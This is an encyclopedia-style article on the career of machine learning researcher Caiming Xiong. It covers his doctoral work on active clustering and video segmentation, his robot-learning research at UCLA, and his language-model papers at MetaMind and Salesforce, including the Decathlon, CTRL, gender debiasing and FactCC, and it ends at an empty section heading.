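# Caiming Xiong's career and research, from computer vision to Salesforce and Recursive

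## Education and computer vision research at Buffalo and UCLA

Caiming Xiong is a machine learning researcher and a co-founder of Recursive (also called Recursive Superintelligence), a company building AI meant to improve itself. He finished a PhD in computer science at the University at Buffalo, State University of New York, in August 2014, then did a postdoc at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He next joined MetaMind, Richard Socher's deep learning startup, and moved to the business software company Salesforce when it bought MetaMind in 2016. He rose to senior vice president at Salesforce AI Research. By May 2026 he had left Salesforce, though some profiles still list him there. An online bibliography, *Caiming Xiong*, lists at least 424 papers under his name from 2009 to 2025.

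Much of that work concerns neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units connected by numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights using examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which can then write, answer questions or produce code. Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

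By convention, machine learning papers usually list the person who did most of the work first and the supervisor last, with a mark when two people share first authorship equally. The order does not show who had which idea. Xiong is listed first on most of the doctoral papers described in this section, and often last or next to last on the later Salesforce papers.

### Degrees and first papers

Xiong's adviser at Buffalo was Jason Corso, a computer vision researcher who is now a professor at the University of Michigan. In his CV, Corso (2025) gives the thesis title as *Learning From and Actively Selecting Pairwise Constraints in Data Science* and Xiong's first post afterwards as UCLA. Neurotree's *Caiming Xiong*, an entry in a database of academic advisers and students, lists the same thesis title, year and adviser.

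His earlier degrees are less certain because only one source lists them. The Org's *Caiming Xiong*, a profile on a site of company organisation charts, lists a B.S. and an M.S. in computer science from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China. The biography on Xiong's homepage, in a copy from about 2021, starts with the doctorate.

The homepage also lists two papers from 2009. *From image parsing to painterly rendering* has as its last author Song-Chun Zhu, a UCLA professor who was later Xiong's senior co-author there. The other paper, on augmented reality, does not include Zhu. The list gives no institution for either paper, and writing one with Zhu does not show that Xiong was at UCLA in 2009, so it is unclear where Xiong did this work.

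### Active clustering

The "pairwise constraints" of the thesis title are statements that two items belong in the same group (a must-link) or in different groups (a cannot-link). People can often make this judgment without being able to name the group. For example, someone who doesn't know a leaf's species can usually see whether two leaves match. *Active Clustering with Model-Based Uncertainty Reduction* (Xiong, Johnson and Corso, 2014) cites error rates for paid online workers of about 1.2% on faces and 1.9% on leaves.

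Metric learning can use such answers to fit a measure of distance under which items that belong together are close. *Efficient Max-Margin Metric Learning*, by Xiong, Corso and David Johnson, another of Corso's doctoral students, won the best paper award at the European Conference on Data Mining in 2012.

Active clustering starts from a different problem, the effort of answering questions about whether pairs of images match. A set of 100 images contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and a set of 10,000 contains about 50 million. If the 100 images show ten breeds of dog, ten images each, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs match, so about nine in ten random questions get the answer "different", which narrows down the groups very little. Xiong and his co-authors cite earlier work that found badly chosen constraints can produce worse groups than no constraints. Corso lists a $399,780 grant from the American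 defence research agency DARPA for active clustering from 2010 to 2012, and another $250,000 to bring the results into use with a defence partner.

The method took shape over several papers. Xiong, Johnson and Corso, in *Spectral Active Clustering via Purification of the k-Nearest Neighbor Graph*, also from the 2012 data mining conference, already measured the uncertainty of single items instead of pairs. A short late-breaking paper at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, *Uncertainty Reduction For Active Image Clustering via a Hybrid Global-Local Uncertainty Model* (2013), set out the selection rule, and the 2014 preprint became a journal article in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. The procedure runs in a loop:

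1. The program picks one image at random and puts it in a "certain set", a group whose membership is known.
2. It sorts all the images into groups. A matrix W holds a similarity score for every pair, and spectral clustering turns that matrix into a few coordinates per image, then groups images whose coordinates lie close together. Where a person has already answered, the answer overwrites the score: 1 for a must-link, −1 for a cannot-link.
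3. It picks the image whose placement should clear up the most uncertainty.
4. It finds the nearest member of each certain set and shows a person the picked image beside each of these in turn, most similar first, until the person says "same". If that never happens, the image starts a new certain set.
5. It regroups everything and repeats, until the person is satisfied or the budget of questions runs out.

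Suppose that 30 of the 100 dog photographs are already in certain sets covering all ten breeds. Placing the next photograph takes at most ten questions, and only one if the most similar set is the right one. The answers then show whether it matches each of the 30 in breed. Placing every photograph this way would settle all 4,950 pairs with fewer than 1,000 questions. The method is meant to stop well before that, since each answer also changes the grouping of images that no question has covered.

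The rule in step 3 multiplies two quantities:

x* = argmax G(x) · H(x)

H(x) is the ambiguity of image x. Let P(c|x) be the share of x's similarity to its 20 nearest neighbours that falls in group c. Then

H(x) = −Σ P(c|x) log P(c|x)

which is the entropy of the image's group membership. It is 0 when all the neighbours sit in one group, about 0.69 when they split evenly between two, and about 1.39 when they split evenly among four.

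G(x) is the influence of the image: how far the coordinates of the whole collection would move if its similarities changed. The coordinates are eigenvectors v of the matrix L = D − W, where D holds the row totals of W, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue λ. Matrix perturbation theory gives the change in eigenvector i when the similarity between x and another image k changes slightly:

dvᵢ/dw = Σ (over p ≠ i) [vᵢᵀ (∂L/∂w) vₚ / (λᵢ − λₚ)] vₚ

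For each eigenvector used in the clustering, the program adds up these changes over one representative k from every certain set, and G is the total size of the results. This formula replaces the much slower approach of rerunning the clustering for each possible answer. To save more time, the program computes G only for a shortlist of the most ambiguous images. From that list, it can choose a somewhat clearer photograph over a very ambiguous one that resembles nothing else, because placing the clearer one would affect where many others go.

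Xiong and colleagues scored the groupings with the Jaccard coefficient. This is the number of pairs that are together in both the program's grouping and the true one, divided by the number that are together in at least one of them. A perfect score is 1. The table compares choosing questions at random, an existing selection method by Jain and Kapoor, and the version of the new rule described above.

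| Data | Constraints | Random pairs | Jain and Kapoor | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs (400 images, 20 breeds) | 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Leaves (1,042 images, 62 species) | 2,500 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Sonar readings (208 items, 2 classes) | 180 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The gap to random questions is very large, but it overstates what the selection rule contributes. Jain and Kapoor's method also used the certain sets, while the random pairs went straight into the clustering without them. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the certain sets, which turn a few answers into many constraints. A run that kept them but picked images at random would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such run with the same clustering method. The gains also come late, with the new method at only 0.075 after 1,000 constraints on the dogs. Asking 3,000 questions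 about 400 images means seven or eight per image, enough for people to have placed many of them directly. On the sonar data, Jain and Kapoor's method was ahead after 50 constraints.

The evidence for multiplying influence by ambiguity is better. On the sonar data, the full rule reached 0.91, compared with 0.79 for ambiguity alone and 0.78 for influence alone. But on a small set of wine measurements, with ten constraints, ambiguity alone did slightly better than the full rule.

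In most of these tests, the answers came from the correct labels rather than from a person. When the researchers made 2% of the answers wrong, progress became slower and noisier, but the method still performed best, while asking random questions now made the groups worse on balance. The program also worked without being given the number of groups. It started with two and added one whenever a new certain set appeared, and on both faces and leaves it eventually matched the runs given the correct number at the start. Xiong later worked with other researchers on applying active clustering to satellite and aerial images.

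### Segmenting long videos

Video segmentation is also a grouping problem, with pixels in place of photographs. A program groups pixels that belong together in space and over time into regions, such as a face or a moving car, so that later software can work with those regions instead of millions of separate pixels. *Streaming Hierarchical Video Segmentation* (Xu, Xiong and Corso, 2012) addressed the amount of memory this takes. The paper lists Xiong and Chenliang Xu, another of Corso's students, as equal first authors. Most methods of the time loaded the whole video at once, so they could not process a live camera feed, and long recordings needed a lot of memory. At only 320 × 240 pixels, three seconds of video took 21 megabytes, half an hour took 12.6 gigabytes and two hours took about 50 gigabytes.

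Their method cuts the video into short blocks, for instance of ten frames, and works through them in order. The regions Sᵢ of block Vᵢ depend only on that block, the block before it and the regions already found there:

Sᵢ = argmin E(Sᵢ | Vᵢ, Sᵢ₋₁, Vᵢ₋₁)

where E stands for whatever measure of a bad segmentation the underlying method uses. Memory never has to hold more than two blocks, however long the video.

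Within a block, the program builds a hierarchy. In the bottom layer, each pixel in each frame is its own region, and each higher layer merges neighbouring regions whose colours differ little compared with the variation inside them. The difficulty is keeping a region's identity from one block to the next. Two entirely new regions may merge freely. A new region may also merge with one that continues from the previous block, and it then takes the older region's label. If both regions contain material from the previous block, they may merge only if the program had already put that material in the same larger region. Otherwise, the merge would contradict a result that the program has already fixed.

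On a standard benchmark, the streaming version performed nearly as well as the same method run on whole videos, and the gap shrank as the blocks grew longer. It also outperformed other streaming methods, though Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of one of them because its code was not public. The design does not allow later frames to correct earlier mistakes. The code went into a public library, which Xu and Corso (2015) later used in *LIBSVX* to compare seven segmentation methods, including streaming ones.

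### Actions and robots at UCLA

At UCLA Xiong worked in the Center for Vision, Cognition, Learning and Autonomy, which Zhu directed. Zhu won the Marr Prize, a leading computer vision award, in 2003, according to the biographical note in Princeton University's *A Cognitive Architecture for Human-Robot Collaborations*. Some of Xiong's work at the center continued the video research. A 2015 paper by Xiaohan Nie, Xiong and Zhu treated action recognition and body pose estimation as a single problem. A 2016 paper with Bo Li as first author was on recognising "car fluents", states of a car that change over time.

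The robot project required more of a vision system, because the system had to watch a person do something and then do it too. *A Unified Framework for Human-Robot Knowledge Transfer* (Shukla, Xiong and Zhu, 2015) describes the project's central data structure, the spatial, temporal and causal And-Or graph. An AND node joins things that are all required, and an OR node joins alternatives. In the spatial part of the graph, AND nodes represent an object's parts (a vehicle has an engine) and OR nodes represent its kinds (a car is one kind of vehicle). In the temporal part, which covers actions, AND nodes represent a series of steps and OR nodes represent different ways of acting. In the causal part, AND nodes represent preconditions that must all hold, and OR nodes represent preconditions of which one is enough.

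The task was folding clothes. A camera recorded colour and depth as a person folded each garment, and the program reduced the garment to its outline and a few key points. It represented actions as forces acting on the state of the cloth. If the combined force pointed in nearly the same direction as the observed end state, the program recorded the action as a cause of the change. It learned by searching for the graph that best explained the video and any accompanying language, building each new version of the graph from the previous one.

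Shukla and colleagues proposed a Knowledge Transfer Test to evaluate the system. A judge scores a person on a task, then a robot taught by that person, then a second robot taught by the first, and finally a new person taught by the second robot. The system passes if all the later scores fall within 10% of the original. Their two-armed robot passed the first stage. For the second, they saved the graph and loaded it into a different type of robot, which also passed. Copying a file is a weak test of teaching, but it shows that the learned skill was not tied to one robot's body. They left the last stage largely unexplored because most people can already fold clothes, and they reported the passes without the judge's scores.

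Xiong was first author and Zhu last on the fuller version, *Robot learning with a spatial, temporal, and causal and-or graph* (2016), presented at the IEEE robotics conference in Stockholm that May. In its abstract, Xiong and his co-authors report that the robot folded cloth accurately after a few demonstrations, using feedback to control its movements, and applied the skill to other articles of clothing. Researchers were still working on robot folding years later. *SSFold* (2024) also relies on human demonstrations, and uses a model of how the cloth is connected to infer the parts of a crumpled garment that the camera cannot see.

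## Language research with Richard Socher at MetaMind and Salesforce

### MetaMind and its purchase

MetaMind sold deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, to companies without their own AI researchers. Socher co-founded it in Palo Alto, California, in 2014, the year he finished a PhD at Stanford. When it launched publicly that December with ten employees, MetaMind (2014) announced $8 million from the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and from Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. Customers could drag pictures or text into a web browser, sort them into categories and get a program trained to recognise those categories. Ready-made tools identified food in photographs, rated the mood of a sentence and measured how close two sentences were in meaning. According to *New Startup Sets Out to Bring Google-Style AI to the Masses* (2014), a news report on the launch,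 the company also did consulting and supplied software to businesses that preferred to run it on their own machines.

Xiong's start date at MetaMind is uncertain. Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm that has invested in Recursive, gives 2014, but 2015 is more likely. He finished his doctorate in August 2014 and went to UCLA first, so a 2014 start would leave at most four months for his postdoc there. A MetaMind paper from June 2015 has eight authors, and he is not one of them. He was publishing from MetaMind by March 2016.

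Salesforce announced the purchase on 4 April 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms, but the price was about $32.8 million in cash, not counting MetaMind's own cash. Salesforce recorded $31.2 million as goodwill, which is what a buyer pays beyond the assets it can list separately. Benioff, who chaired Salesforce and owned more than a tenth of MetaMind, received about $6 million from the sale. MetaMind's service closed to free users on 4 May and to monthly subscribers on 4 June. Socher wrote in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat that Salesforce planned to build the technology into its own services.

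Socher became chief scientist at Salesforce and led its research. He stayed for several years, according to Amplify Partners, and Xiong lists papers with him from as late as 2021. Their frequent coauthors included James Bradbury and Victor Zhong, who were at MetaMind by 2015, and Stephen Merity, who shared first authorship with Xiong on a 2016 MetaMind paper. Bryan McCann and Nitish Shirish Keskar, also frequent coauthors, were first authors on the group's best-known language papers of 2018 and 2019.

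### Dynamic memory networks

*Ask Me Anything* (Kumar, Ondruska and colleagues, June 2015), which Xiong did not co-author, introduced the dynamic memory network, a neural network that answers questions about a text. Kumar and colleagues argued that most language tasks can be turned into such questions. Their network did well when the training examples marked which sentences contained the evidence, but poorly on a larger set of puzzles without those marks. In *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering* (2016), Xiong, Merity and Socher removed the need for the marks and extended the method to images. Xiong had trained in computer vision, but the paper does not list who worked on which part.

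In a three-sentence story, for example, Mary picks up the ball, John goes to the garden, and Mary walks to the kitchen. To answer where the ball is, the network has to connect the first sentence to the third, because no sentence mentions both the ball and the kitchen.

The program first turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding up vectors for its words, weighted by position so that word order affects the result. Two gated recurrent units (GRUs), small networks that keep a running state and replace part of it at each step, then process the sentences in order, one forwards and the other backwards. The sum of their outputs gives a "fact" for each sentence that also reflects the sentences around it. For images, a separate network divides the picture into a 14 × 14 grid and represents each of the 196 squares with 512 numbers. The program goes through the squares in a snaking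 line and treats each one like a sentence.

The network also turns the question into a vector, q, and sets its initial memory, m, equal to q. It then makes several passes over the facts. On each pass, it compares every fact with the question and the current memory, and turns the comparisons into weights gᵢ that add up to 1. In the example, the first pass should give most weight to the sentence about the ball. The memory then contains information about Mary, so the second pass can give more weight to the sentence about the kitchen.

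The new part was how the network combines the facts once it has these weights:

hᵢ = gᵢ · h̃ᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) · hᵢ₋₁

Here hᵢ₋₁ is the running state before fact i, and h̃ᵢ is a proposed new state computed from that fact and the old state. The network skips the fact if gᵢ is 0 and replaces the old state with the proposed one if gᵢ is 1. A standard GRU has a similar formula, but its gate doesn't depend on the question. Standard attention uses the question, but it takes a weighted sum of the facts, which loses their order. Suppose two facts each get a weight of 0.5. The weighted sum is the same whichever comes first. With the gated formula and a starting state of zero, the result is 0.5h̃₂ + 0.25h̃₁, so the later fact counts for more. That helps the network answer where Mary is after she goes to the kitchen and then to the hall.

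The final state of the pass, c, updates the memory:

mᵗ = ReLU(Wᵗ[mᵗ⁻¹; cᵗ; q] + b)

The brackets join the old memory, the new summary and the question into one long vector. Wᵗ and b are learned weights, and each pass has its own Wᵗ. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. After the last pass (the third, in the text experiments), the network produces an answer from the memory and the question.

Xiong and colleagues tested the improved network on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of artificial puzzle. The average error fell from 11.8% for the original network to 2.8%, compared with 4.2% for the best competing system tested on all 20. Most of the improvement came from the new way of encoding sentences, which alone reduced the error to 3.9%. The gated formula reduced it to 3.3%, and the new memory update reduced it to 2.8%. The network still got 45.3% of the questions wrong on basic induction, where the answer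 has to be inferred from similar cases, compared with 0.4% for a simpler memory network. Results on some other puzzles varied so much between runs that the researchers trained the network ten times and kept the version with the best validation result.

On a large set of questions about photographs, the network scored 60.4%, ahead of the previous best of 58.9%. Much of this accuracy was possible without the images, since a baseline that saw only the questions scored 48.1% on the development data, compared with the network's 60.3%. Seeing the image hardly helped on questions with numerical answers (36.8% against 36.7%) and helped most on open questions (48.3% against 27.1%). *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, judged the results competitive and noted that GRUs seemed to cope with both positions in a picture and the order of events in a story, although the two differ.

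### Papers between the memory networks and the Decathlon

Several of the group's next papers supplied parts for a more general system. Dynamic coattention networks (2017), by Xiong, Zhong and Socher, compute a representation of the passage that depends on the question, and vice versa. Pointer sentinel mixture models (2017), with Merity as first author and Xiong second, let a language model either copy a recent word or choose one from its vocabulary, which helps with rare names. That paper also introduced WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles for testing language models. In Seq2SQL (2017), Zhong, Xiong and Socher trained a network to turn questions into database queries and released the WikiSQL dataset. A later paper on dialogue, *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2019, a leading conference on language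 processing. Its system tracks what a user has asked for, such as a restaurant's area and price range, and generates each value as text. Chien-Sheng Wu was the first author and Xiong the fourth of six.

### The Natural Language Decathlon

In 2018, researchers usually built a separate model for each language task. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) proposed a benchmark that required a single model to perform every task. Xiong was the third of four authors, before Socher. The team rewrote every example in ten existing datasets as a question, a text (the context) and an answer. For translation, the context is an English sentence and the question is "What is the translation from English to German?" For database queries, the context lists the names of a table's columns. For logical inference, the context is one sentence, and the question contains a second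 sentence and the three possible answers: entailment, neutral or contradiction.

Their model had the same weights and the same parts for all ten tasks. It used an extended form of coattention to relate the question and context, then wrote the answer one word at a time. For each word w, it combined three probabilities:

p(w) = γ p_vocabulary(w) + (1 − γ)[λ p_context(w) + (1 − λ) p_question(w)]

For each word, the model computes two numbers between 0 and 1, γ and λ, that determine where the word comes from. If γ is high, the model chooses the word from a fixed vocabulary. If γ is low, it copies the word from the context when λ is high and from the question when λ is low. Although nobody specified which source suited which task, the trained model mostly copied from the context for questions about Wikipedia passages, copied from the question when it listed the possible answers, and chose from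 the vocabulary when writing German.

Each task has a score from 0 to 100, and the "decaScore" is the sum, with a maximum of 1,000. The best joint model scored 571.7. The table compares its validation scores with those of ten copies of the same design, each trained on one task.

| Task | Measure | Ten separate models | One joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Word overlap (F1) | 75.5 | 74.3 |
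| English to German translation | BLEU | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| News summaries | ROUGE | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Exact match | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | Exact match | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| Who did what to whom | Word overlap (F1) | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Relations between things, including unseen kinds | F1 | 15.6 | 34.7 |
| Tracking a restaurant booking | Exact match | 84.4 | 84.1 |
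| Questions to database queries | Exact match | 72.6 | 58.7 |
| What a pronoun refers to | Exact match | 52.4 | 48.4 |

BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words and phrases a text shares with one written by a person. The ten separate models' scores add up to 586.1, so the single model came close to their total with far fewer weights. McCann and colleagues wrote that it did nearly as well or better on each task, but the table doesn't support that for translation, where the score almost halved, or for database queries. In the total, a 19-point gain on relation extraction offsets much of these losses. Adding the scores also treats a point of BLEU as equal to a point of accuracy. The pronoun task has two possible answers, and neither score on it is clearly better than guessing.

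The order of training also affected the score. Starting with the easier tasks lowered it sharply. Training first on only the Wikipedia questions, one of the harder tasks, and then adding the other nine tasks raised it from 562.7 to 571.7.

The researchers trained the model to label film reviews "positive" or "negative". When they later replaced those words in the question with "happy" and "angry", or with "supportive" and "unsupportive", accuracy fell only slightly, because the model could copy the new labels from the question. It also classified Amazon reviews with 82.1% accuracy and Yelp reviews with 80.8%, without further training.

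### CTRL

By 2019 the group had moved to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer uses attention to relate every word to the words before it, without the running state of a recurrent network. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer with 1.63 billion weights to give users more control over what a language model writes. They called it the largest language model publicly released to date. Xiong was the fourth of five authors.

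The method adds a label, or control code, to the text. The training data came to 140 gigabytes and included Wikipedia, books, news, Amazon reviews and posts from 45 sections of the discussion site Reddit. Keskar and colleagues cut it into short sequences and put a code for the source at the start of each one. The model then learned to predict every word from the words before it and the code c:

p(x|c) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

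To get a certain kind of text, a user puts the same code before the opening words. Given the code Horror and the opening "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider with burning tears. With the code Reviews, it continued "is a tool and this one does the job well" and gave the knife four stars. Web addresses also worked as codes. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained 2007, and about Trump and May when it contained 2018.

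The evidence for this control is a set of sample texts, with no count of how often the output matched its code. Text that matched a style could still be inconsistent. In one sample, under the code Relationships, the narrator calls a neighbour a jerk and then describes the neighbours as really nice people. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) noted that the method requires someone to build a labelled dataset and train a large model from scratch, and that users can then choose only from the codes in the data. People now normally control language models with ordinary language instead. CTRL's repetition penalty, a smaller idea, has lasted better. To stop the model repeating itself, the researchers divided the scores of words it had already used by about 1.2 before choosing the next word, and many programs for running language models still offer a similar penalty.

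Keskar and colleagues released the full model and discussed misuse in a section titled "CTRL-ALT-DEL". They argued that openness and the ability to repeat results are central to science, but acknowledged that the research could be misused. They cited evidence that voluntary moratoriums by researchers had not been enough to govern such technologies. Before the release, they held an exercise to imagine malicious uses and asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, to review their plans. They released the model with a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and an email address where users could report how they were using it. The paper does not list the malicious uses they imagined, so readers cannot judge whether the precautions matched them.

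Early evidence suggested little immediate harm from models of this size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's much larger GPT-3, describes monitoring forums where people discuss disinformation and fraud. Since the spring of 2019, the researchers had found few experiments with language models there and no successful uses. They expected such models to become more attractive to malicious users as reliability and control improved.

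### The prompt engineering claim

At Recursive's launch in May 2026, Xiong was presented as a co-inventor of prompt engineering. Amplify Partners writes that he "authored a paper that invented prompt engineering back in 2018". It also credits Socher with the invention and names the Decathlon as the paper. Socher's own biography lists the invention among his achievements. The World Economic Forum's profile page, *Richard Socher*, has almost the same wording, so it adds little independent support. All these sources have reasons to present the two men favourably.

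Whether the claim holds depends partly on how one defines prompt engineering. A prompt is the input that a user gives to a model to guide its output. In *The Prompt Report*, a survey of the field, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) define prompt engineering as developing a prompt by repeatedly changing how one writes it. The Decathlon included part of this. Its input described the task in ordinary language, so one model could switch tasks when the question changed, and the test with new labels measured the effect of changing the wording. But McCann and colleagues did not search for wordings that gave better answers. The model also learned its ten tasks from labelled examples, ranging from 80 for pronouns to 840,000 for relations between things.

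The question format was also older. McCann and colleagues cited the original dynamic memory network paper for it, and the tasks in two of their ten datasets had already been converted into questions. Xiong did not co-author the memory network paper.

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) removed the need for labelled training on each task. They were trained to predict large amounts of general text, and users could then get them to do a task by writing a suitable opening. With GPT-3, a user could write "Translate English to French:" followed by a word, or include a few worked examples, without changing the model's weights. Wording became far more important because users could improve the results just by rewriting the input. Prompt engineering in the current sense grew out of this practice.

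Later researchers gave the Decathlon some credit, but for a narrower contribution. The GPT-3 paper credits it with first formalising the use of natural-language instructions for multitask models, in a setting with labelled training data. In CTRL, Keskar and colleagues cited both the Decathlon and GPT-2 for using language to control such models, and presented their own codes partly as a way to spare users from learning to write prompts. Schulhoff and colleagues call CTRL's codes a forerunner of prompts, but do not mention the Decathlon in their short history. They trace the first use of prompts with generative AI to a different 2018 paper, by Fan and colleagues, and the term "prompt engineering" to 2021.

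The Decathlon was therefore an important early step towards giving a general model instructions in ordinary language, which is how people usually use such models now, though calling it the invention of prompt engineering goes too far. Xiong shares the credit for it with McCann, Keskar and Socher, and it is not clear from the paper which of them had the idea.

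## Research on bias, factual errors and safe code

Xiong co-authored papers on faults in AI language systems, including gender bias, summaries that contradict their source and insecure program code. He was last author of the paper on gender bias and a middle author of the others described here.

### Gender bias in word embeddings

A word embedding gives each word a fixed vector, which a program learns from the words that tend to appear nearby. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, so "nurse" is close to "caregiver". Embeddings also pick up stereotypes. In a widely used one trained on Google News, "programmer" is closer to "man" and "homemaker" to "woman". Programs that use these vectors can inherit the bias, for example by assuming that "he" in a sentence refers to the doctor.

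The best-known remedy was Hard Debias, which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016. It takes ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", subtracts one vector from the other in each pair, and finds the main direction that the differences share. Call this direction g, with length 1. For each word that should be neutral, the method removes the part of its vector w that lies along g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

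If g were (1, 0) and the vector for "doctor" were (0.3, 0.8), the new vector would be (0, 0.8). Words such as "mother" keep their gender component.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, argued that word frequency distorts g, the direction in a word embedding that represents gender. Tianlu Wang did the research as an intern at Salesforce, and Xiong was the last of six authors. Earlier work had found that common and rare words occupy different regions of an embedding, regardless of meaning. To test whether this affects gender, Wang and colleagues doubled the number of sentences containing "boy" in a large collection of text and trained the embedding again. The difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its direction shifted relative to the other pairs. Changing the frequency of "daughter"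 had a similar effect. These results support the argument, but the experiment covered only two words and did not include a second training run on unchanged text, which would have shown how much the vectors move by chance.

Their method adds a step before Hard Debias:

1. Subtract the average vector from every word, then find the directions along which the vectors vary most. Earlier work had linked the strongest of these to word frequency.
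2. Remove one such direction, u, using the same formula as above with u in place of g, and apply Hard Debias.
3. Take the 500 words most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women, and let a clustering program sort them into two groups. Measure how well the groups match gender.
4. Repeat for each candidate direction. Choose the one whose removal makes the groups match gender least, remove it from the whole embedding, and apply Hard Debias.

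The rule picks the direction whose removal best hides gender from the clustering program. It never measures frequency in that direction, so its connection to frequency is indirect.

The main tests used GloVe, an embedding with 300 numbers per word, trained on Wikipedia. One test measured how well a program worked out whom a pronoun refers to. In one pair of sentences, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" was overwhelmed with clients. The gap is the difference in score between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that go against it.

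| Test | Original | Hard Debias | Double-Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words grouped by gender (chance is 50%) | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| Pronoun gap, where the reader needs context | 29.0 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Pronoun gap, where grammar settles the answer | 15.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Link between names and career or family words (effect size) | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| Word analogies answered correctly | 70.8% | 70.6% | 70.4% |

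The pronoun results are the best evidence for the new method, because that test was not used to choose the method's direction. On the sentences that need context, though, part of the improvement came from a lower score on stereotypical cases, which fell from 77.7 to 66.0. The score on the other cases rose from 48.2 to 58.3. The grouping result is less convincing, since the direction was chosen using the same test and the same words. The link between men's names and careers, and between women's names and family, was nearly the same as with Hard Debias and remained statistically significant.

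The year before, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that such methods mostly hide bias. Removing g leaves "nurse" no closer to "she" than to "he", but still close to "receptionist" and "teacher". Most similarities between neutral words survive, and they preserve the stereotype. After Hard Debias, a clustering program still separated 1,000 gendered words with 92.5% accuracy. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on the vectors of 1,000 words to predict the original gender association of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before debiasing. They worried that a program for sorting CVs could still favour men by using words with a male association, even if its input contained no explicitly gendered words.

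Double-Hard Debias answers part of this objection. Wang and colleagues adopted the clustering test and brought its accuracy close to chance. They did not repeat the classifier test, which is harder to pass because a trained classifier can use faint patterns that clustering misses. The two papers' clustering figures are also hard to compare, because on the word2vec embedding Hard Debias alone left 74.3% accuracy in Wang and colleagues' test and 92.5% in Gonen and Goldberg's.

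Large language models made the method less useful because it edits a fixed table of vectors. In a transformer, a word's vector changes from layer to layer and depends on the rest of the text, so later layers can recreate an association removed from the input vectors. Wang and colleagues already cited evidence of gender bias in these context-dependent vectors. Developers now address bias mainly through training data and further training on preferred answers, and they test what the model writes. Researchers still remove directions from models' internal vectors, often to study traits other than gender.

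### Checking summaries against the source

By 2019, neural networks could write fluent summaries of news articles, but up to 30% of the summaries contained factual errors. One article quoted a publicist, Angela Moore, as saying that the musician B.B. King was back home with his grandchildren, but a summary described Moore as being at home with "his grandchildren". *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced FactCC, a program trained to find such errors. Xiong was the third of four authors, and the paper appeared in 2020 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

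Labelling enough real summaries by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers made their own errors. They took random sentences from news articles and kept some as correct examples. They produced more correct examples by translating sentences into another language and back, which changes the wording but should keep the meaning. For the false examples, a program did one of four things:

- replaced a name with another name from the article
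- replaced a number or date with another from the article
- changed a pronoun, for instance from "his" to "your"
- added or removed a "not"

It also occasionally repeated or deleted words, so the checker would learn to handle clumsy writing. This produced about a million examples, half of them false.

FactCC is based on BERT, a transformer that Google had trained on a large amount of text. It takes the whole article and one sentence of the summary as input, and classifies the sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the article. It uses the whole article because the evidence may be spread over several sentences. A second version, FactCCX, also highlights the relevant passage in the article and the probable mistake in the summary.

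The researchers labelled 503 sentences from real summarisation systems and tested the checker on them. FactCC scored 74.2% on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent sentences. Guessing would score 50%. The same BERT model scored only 51.5% after training on a standard dataset for logical inference and 52.1% after training on a fact-checking dataset. Training on artificial errors that resembled the real ones therefore worked much better than training on human labels for a different task. The advantage was smaller on a test from other researchers, in which the checker had to pick the correct sentence from a pair. FactCC chose wrongly 30.0% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the best earlier system.

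An accuracy of 74% is too low for a checker to work unsupervised, but FactCCX also helped people. Its highlights cut the time paid online workers took per example from 225 seconds to 178. They also raised the workers' agreement with each other from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still poor on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the mistakes FactCC missed were ones of common sense, which are hard to produce with simple rules. It checked one summary sentence at a time, so it could not find contradictions between sentences. It also could not check whether the article itself was true.

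Similar small checkers are still in use. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an AI system that research groups can run on their own computers. The system uses a model called MiniCheck to compare each claim in an answer with the retrieved documents. An outside model might do better, but would require sending private data elsewhere. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, MiniCheck scored 0.950 on answers to questions but only 0.708 and 0.723 on two other kinds of text, so a checker that works well on one task may not be reliable on another.

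### What SummEval found about automatic scores

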